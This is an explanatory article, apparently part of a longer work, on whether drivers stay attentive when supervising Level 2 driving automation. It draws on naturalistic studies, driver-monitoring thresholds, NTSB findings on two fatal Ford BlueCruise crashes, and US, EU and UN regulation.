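Ordinary trips do not end with a staged hazard, and a driver may use the same supervised system every day for years. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers passed a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise in autumn 2026. BlueCruise is a Level 2 feature, so its design required a driver on the loop for all of those miles.

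### What drivers do in daily use

In a naturalistic study, researchers put recorders in people's cars and let them drive as usual for weeks or months. One of the largest on automation is MIT's. Wang and Zhou (2026) list it at 122 participants and 511,000 miles in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. Alberto Morando and colleagues used naturalistic recordings to study where drivers looked around the time they switched off Tesla's Autopilot.

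*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026), the US accident investigators' report on two BlueCruise crashes, reviews several studies with similar results. Morando's group and others found that drivers' glances away from the road had longer average and maximum durations at Level 2 than in manual driving. Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found that drivers also handled phones and in-car screens more. In their 2025 work, drivers did this considerably more with a carmaker's later system, which steered for longer without a break, than with its earlier one. That fits the suggestion that having to steer helps keep drivers' eyes on the road.

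It is harder to say how much of the difference the automation causes, because drivers choose when to switch it on. Suppose a driver uses her phone 6 per cent of the time on open motorways and 2 per cent of the time in dense traffic, whether or not the automation is on. If open motorways make up 80 per cent of her automated driving time and 20 per cent of her manual driving time, with dense traffic making up the rest, she will use her phone for 5.2 per cent of the automated time and 2.8 per cent of the manual time. Her phone use would be almost twice as high with the automation on, even though the automation had no effect on it.

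Researchers can control for driver, road, speed and traffic by matching each automated stretch of driving to a manual one. Comparing the seconds before and after a driver switches the system off is a weaker method, since an approaching junction may have led her both to switch it off and to look at the road. Even with matching, if a driver switches the feature on because she wants to write a message, messaging and automation will occur together on every kind of road. To separate them, researchers would have to decide on which days she may use the feature, and the study would then no longer be fully naturalistic.

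Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared the crash rates of Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 features with those of the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance systems, such as automatic emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates. This counts against the idea that the features make driving safer, but it doesn't show that inattentive supervisors were crashing more often, because the study compared cars with and without the features, not miles driven with them on and off.

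Many drivers therefore probably spend some of their supervised driving out of the loop. These results do not show how much, because a long glance away from the road is only a sign that a driver may have stopped following the traffic.

### Sixteen thousand takeovers

Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking back control, from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the moment the automation disengaged. All the recordings came from equipment based on openpilot, driver assistance software that owners install themselves, but in about two-thirds of the clips the carmaker's own system was driving and the equipment only recorded.

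Many takeovers are unrelated to danger, such as when drivers switch off the automation to turn or to stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou reviewed the clips by hand and kept 6,206 in which the car was simply holding its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act while the automation was still on.

The median gap between the driver's action and the disengagement was only 0.08 seconds. In many cars pressing the brake switches the automation off, so the order of events largely reflects how the switch works, rather than vigilant drivers stepping in before the system disengaged on its own. Wang and Zhou say the order depends on the system's logic as well as on the driver.

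In 2,031 cases in the same study, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time-to-collision curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

This looks alarming, but some of it is arithmetic. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the driver's car is slowing than the one ahead, the time to collision is *s*/*c*, and it changes at a rate of

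−1 + *sb*/*c*²

With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the time to collision is 6 seconds. It keeps falling until the braking deceleration *b* exceeds 5²/30, or 0.83 m/s². If a driver brakes gently at first, it will therefore fall for a while, even if she noticed the car ahead in good time. The same happens when a driver approaches a slower car while driving manually, so researchers need matched manual cases to tell whether the fall is worse after automation.

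Wang and Zhou's model provides the best evidence that some of these drivers were on the loop. They modelled how drivers brake after taking over, then calculated how a human driver would have behaved in the seconds before. They measured looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. Drivers were more likely to take over when looming in the automated car exceeded the model's prediction. For each extra 0.01 per second, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher. A driver who steps in because the car is braking later than they would have must have been following both the traffic and the car. But the effect is modest. Adding this excess to the other information raised the model's score for telling takeovers from ordinary driving from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

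The dataset also omits the drivers most relevant to the out-of-the-loop concept. If a driver fails to notice that her car is closing on a lorry but the system brakes in time, there is no takeover, so the dataset has no clip of the event. The released files also contain no gaze data, so researchers cannot distinguish a driver who had been watching the road for ten minutes from one who looked up from her phone at the last moment.

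### From a first warning to a stop

Carmakers try to keep drivers on the loop with driver monitoring systems, which use sensors to estimate whether the driver is attending and warn her if she isn't. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column estimates which of several zones the driver is looking at, and only the windscreen counts as attentive. The NTSB describes the sequence in hands-free mode:

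1. The driver looks away from the road for 5 seconds without a break. If she is looking at the instrument display, a warning appears there. If she is looking anywhere else, the car also sounds a chime.
2. If the first warning was only visual and she still hasn't looked up 3 seconds later, the chime follows.
3. If she goes on looking away, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning that she can feel.
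4. If none of this works, the car brakes. It slows to 10 km/h if it can see the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, and stops completely if it can't see the lines.

The driver can end the sequence by looking at the road. A look of 0.2 seconds is normally enough to restart the 5-second count.

Ford's other mode requires hands on the wheel. In this mode, the car also checks for steering torque and shows its first hands-off warning after 15 seconds without detecting any.

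Older cars relied almost entirely on the steering wheel to monitor the driver. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, compared seven carmakers' Level 2 systems from around 2017. Only Cadillac's used a camera to check the driver, and Infiniti's seemed not to react to disengaged drivers. Tesla's had the most warning stages. After a first message to hold the wheel, the display began to pulse at 2 seconds, and the car beeped at 15 and 25 seconds. At 30 seconds, it locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip and began to slow down. The hazard lights came on at 37 seconds. A car at 110 km/h travels more than 900 metres in the first 30 seconds.

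A driver can also satisfy a torque sensor with very little hand contact. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

Driver-monitoring cameras are an improvement, but how much they help depends on the thresholds the carmaker chooses. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter thresholds for its top rating.

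| | Ford cars of 2022, hands-free | Euro NCAP, for a top rating |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they add up to 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated short looks |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

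Each difference in the table bears on one of the two crashes that the NTSB investigated.

### San Antonio: a driver the car recorded as attentive

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with hands-free BlueCruise on. He was following directions to a charging station. At 74.7 mph (120 km/h), his car hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing its driver. Neither the man nor the car had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

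The monitoring system had saved the last five seconds of his gaze:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Centre screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Centre screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

Over five seconds, he looked at the road for a total of one second, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning because each brief look at the road restarted its count.

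The driver had received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This is slightly too high, because the glance that triggered the first warning must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash. Without the part of that glance that came before the last 30 seconds, the minimum is 10 seconds.

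The driver was out of the loop by the working group's definition. BlueCruise was controlling the steering and speed, and he wasn't monitoring, since the NTSB judged his glances at the road too brief for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard. He told the police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, and he may have believed it, since he was looking up every second or two.

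A different rule, the simple buffer described earlier for AttenD2.0, would have caught this pattern. The buffer holds two seconds of attention and fills and drains at the same rate. If it had been full five seconds before the crash, the first look at the screen would have left 0.6 seconds, the look at the road would have raised that to 1.0, and the second look at the screen would have emptied it 2.2 seconds before the impact. The Honda was then about 73 metres away, so a warning might have come too late to save anyone, but the program would at least have classed the driver as inattentive.

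A system using Euro NCAP's thresholds would have warned him sooner during the two long glances, but it might not have warned him in those last seconds. If he then looked at the road for two full seconds after the second warning, the count of short looks would have restarted, and the four seconds he spent looking at the screen would not have reached the limit.

Above 65 mph (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control was designed not to slow down for a vehicle that it had never detected moving, because the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and cause unnecessary braking. The owner's manual did not mention this limit, so the driver may not have known how much depended on his attention. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not act, and Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to recognise a stationary car in conditions like these.

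### Philadelphia: eyes forward, probably on a phone

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman was using hands-free BlueCruise in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. She was driving at about 72 mph (116 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in her lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai behind it to help. Again, nobody braked or steered before her car hit the Hyundai, and both men died.

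In this case, the driver appeared from her gaze record to be supervising perfectly. According to the monitoring system, she looked at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before the crash. A single picture from two seconds before the crash shows her upright, with both eyes open, her forearms apparently on the wheel and a rectangular object in her left hand.

The investigators sat another person in the same position in the same kind of car and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded him as looking through the windscreen every time. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it doesn't capture what is between the wheel and the windscreen.

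The NTSB attributes the crash to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, to distraction, probably by the phone, and to overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. The driver was not in physical control, because forearms resting on a wheel don't steer it. She was out of the loop if she was reading the phone, or if she was looking over it at the road but was too drunk to take in what she saw, since monitoring requires understanding. She may instead have recognised the stopped cars but been too impaired to act in the time she had. She would then have been on the loop, and a record of gaze can't rule that out. Out of the loop is much more likely, but that classification rests on the picture and the investigators' test, and the car's own assessment indicated that she was attentive.

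Ford replied, in a CNN story carried by KTVZ, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the findings, because the cars largely worked as Ford had designed them to. The design relied on drivers watching the road, and the two drivers were not doing so.

### Katy: a foot on the accelerator

The two Ford drivers did not use the controls, but the driver in a fatal Tesla crash reportedly did. In June 2026, his Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), crossed a lawn and went through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room. He told the police that the car's self-driving software had been on. In *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, Condon (2026) reports the NTSB's finding that he had overridden the software by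 pressing the accelerator all the way down.

Braking usually ends automated driving, but pressing the accelerator often doesn't. Wang and Zhou excluded accelerator presses from their timing of first actions because, depending on the car, they may either override the automation or disengage it. A driver who overrides the speed control has taken back half of the physical control, but the car may still be steering and a display may still show that the system is on.

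The Katy driver was therefore physically controlling the speed, whatever he believed. It is less clear from Condon's account who was steering, and even less clear whether the driver was monitoring the situation. If he thought the software was accelerating when his own foot was pressing the accelerator, he had misunderstood the state of the automation, which the working group counts as part of the driving situation. He would then have been out of the loop while controlling the car's speed, like a driver who steers by hand while typing. But he may have known that he was accelerating, or have told the police something that suited him.

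A crash like this is hard to classify when counting crashes "with automation engaged". Since 2021, the US regulator NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any point within 30 seconds of the crash. This rule is sensible for finding cases, but the driver in a reported crash could have been on the loop, out of the loop or back in the loop by the time of impact.

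### The US investigations

NHTSA has several inquiries open into the supervised system that Tesla now sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The position in July 2026, as Condon describes it, was this:

- An investigation from 2024 had moved up to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. It covers 3.2 million cars and began with crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility.
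- A second investigation, opened in 2025, concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the system.
- The agency was also examining the Katy crash, one of 46 special crash investigations of Tesla's driver assistance in ten years.

The first of these is the most relevant to supervision. A Level 2 driver is responsible for noticing fog herself, whether or not the system alerts her. But if she has learned to expect an alert when the camera can't see, she will wrongly take its absence to mean that the camera still can.

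In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, published in November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) used filings with NHTSA to report further deaths. They pointed out that the public versions of these filings are redacted. Without the redacted parts, outsiders can seldom tell what the driver was doing.

In a newer inquiry, opened on 21 September 2026, NHTSA is conducting a preliminary investigation of the devices that Comma sells to run openpilot. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that eleven people were injured, and TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes* puts the number of vehicles at more than 30,000. The cars appear to have hit stationary or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane, as both Fords did.

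*第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (IT Home, 2026) relays details of what seems to be one of the fatal cases. In Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. The Toyota had FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot maintained by third parties. Comma's devices watch the driver with a camera, and the company tells drivers to be ready to take over at once, but someone who modifies the software may also change how it monitors the driver.

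Nobody has yet established what these drivers were doing. Du Yongfang (2026), in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查*, adds that a Comma device can have power without openpilot controlling the car. Investigators therefore have to determine whether openpilot or the driver was steering before they can ask whether the driver was monitoring the system.

The number of reported crashes is a poor guide to which systems keep drivers attentive, because carmakers can report only the crashes they learn about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents under NHTSA's rule, about 85 per cent of the total, while most other carmakers reported a few dozen at most. Tesla's cars notify the company of crashes automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

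### Checking engagement and checking availability

United Nations vehicle rules treat supervised and Level 3 driving differently, much as Merat and colleagues separate monitoring from receptivity. Under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems the driver has to supervise, the car must check the driver's hands and eyes for engagement and escalate its warnings if the driver is not engaged. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road, and the car instead checks that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking or deliberate head or body movements.

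A driver reading a novel would fail the first check and could pass the second, while a sleeping driver should fail both. A car that checked only whether a Level 2 driver was awake would have passed the driver in San Antonio.

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations also adopted the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems. According to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), it covers safety management, documentation, testing and the safety of vehicles once they are on the road. The listed duties all fall on manufacturers rather than the person in the driver's seat. "Automated driving system" is SAE's term for Levels 3 to 5, so the regulation is not aimed at the supervised features in these crashes.

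The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver is steering or supervising. The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB asked for one in 2020, and in 2026 it recommended that NHTSA require systems that count repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. Shepardson reports for Reuters that NTSB board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership".

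In the absence of a standard, American buyers can consult ratings from *Consumer Reports*, which began to rate Level 2 systems in 2023, and the IIHS, which followed in 2024. The IIHS tests how accurately a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hands, and whether a weight hung on the steering wheel can fool it. These tests would expose some of the weaknesses in Ford's BlueCruise. But the two organisations disagreed about some of the same cars, and according to the NTSB, both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors. A good rating therefore means that a system is harder to cheat than others on sale, but nobody has shown that drivers of highly rated cars understand the traffic better.

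None of these checks measures monitoring as the working group defined it. They test whether the driver has looked away, or applied no force to the wheel, for longer than a set time, so they can catch clear lapses but not a lack of understanding. Most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track reported that they had mistakenly expected the car to brake by itself. Even a camera that could see through the phone in Philadelphia would not reveal whether the driver had that expectation.

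### Whether warnings keep drivers on the loop

Warnings make drivers look up. The San Antonio driver responded to every one that the NTSB describes. Earlier in the trip, the car had twice prompted him to hold the wheel, and both times it detected his hands within two seconds. After the two warnings about his eyes, he made several shorter glances away from the road instead of looking away for 5 seconds at a stretch. That may have been chance, since reading a map takes repeated looks. But drivers learn what stops a warning, and if 0.2 seconds of looking ahead is enough, a driver can meet the system's requirement without taking in anything about the road.

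Drivers may also come to treat frequent warnings as a chore, even when the warnings are correct. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues studied drivers' everyday use of a Level 2 system that required hands on the wheel. The initial hands-off warning appeared every 3.2 miles (5.1 km) on average, or about every three minutes at motorway speed. Some of these warnings may have been false alarms, since a torque sensor can miss a light grip.

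In an IIHS survey of owners of cars from three manufacturers, between 12 and 52 per cent, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving. Those who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving.

Cabrall and colleagues looked for ways to prevent driver inattention, complaining that carmakers mostly reacted to it after it had begun. They sorted these methods into six groups and counted how often influential studies of human supervision, in driving, aviation and other fields, recommended each group.

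| Approach | What it could mean in a car | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Do not sell Level 2 at all | Under about 5% |
| Supervise less | Limit where or for how long the feature works | About 50% |
| Make it feel less like supervising | Let driver and car share the steering | Under about 20% |
| Train, select or reward drivers | Give a score for attentive driving | About 50% |
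| Support the driver's understanding | Show what the car has and hasn't detected | About 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings | Ask for more attention near a slip road | About 70% or more |

The percentages measure how often researchers recommend each solution, not how well it works. The most obvious solution is to stop asking people to supervise, which they do badly, but researchers recommend this least often. One reason may be that researchers who study how to improve supervision have usually accepted that someone will supervise.

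Ford already used the second approach by limiting hands-free BlueCruise to mapped motorways. The NTSB approves of that restriction but wants it to go further. It criticises Ford for allowing hands-free driving in roadworks with reduced speed limits, and for letting drivers set the speed up to 20 mph above the limit even when the car's speed assistance is on.

The NTSB sees more promise in sharing the steering between the system and the driver. If a lane-keeping system yields to a light push on the wheel and holds its line less exactly, the driver can feel that it is imperfect and has a reason to keep steering. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which drivers stayed more engaged with such a design, although lane keeping was less precise. The benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel. BlueCruise also let drivers make small steering corrections without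 switching it off, but it did not require them to in hands-free mode, and neither of the two drivers was doing so when their cars reached the stopped vehicles.
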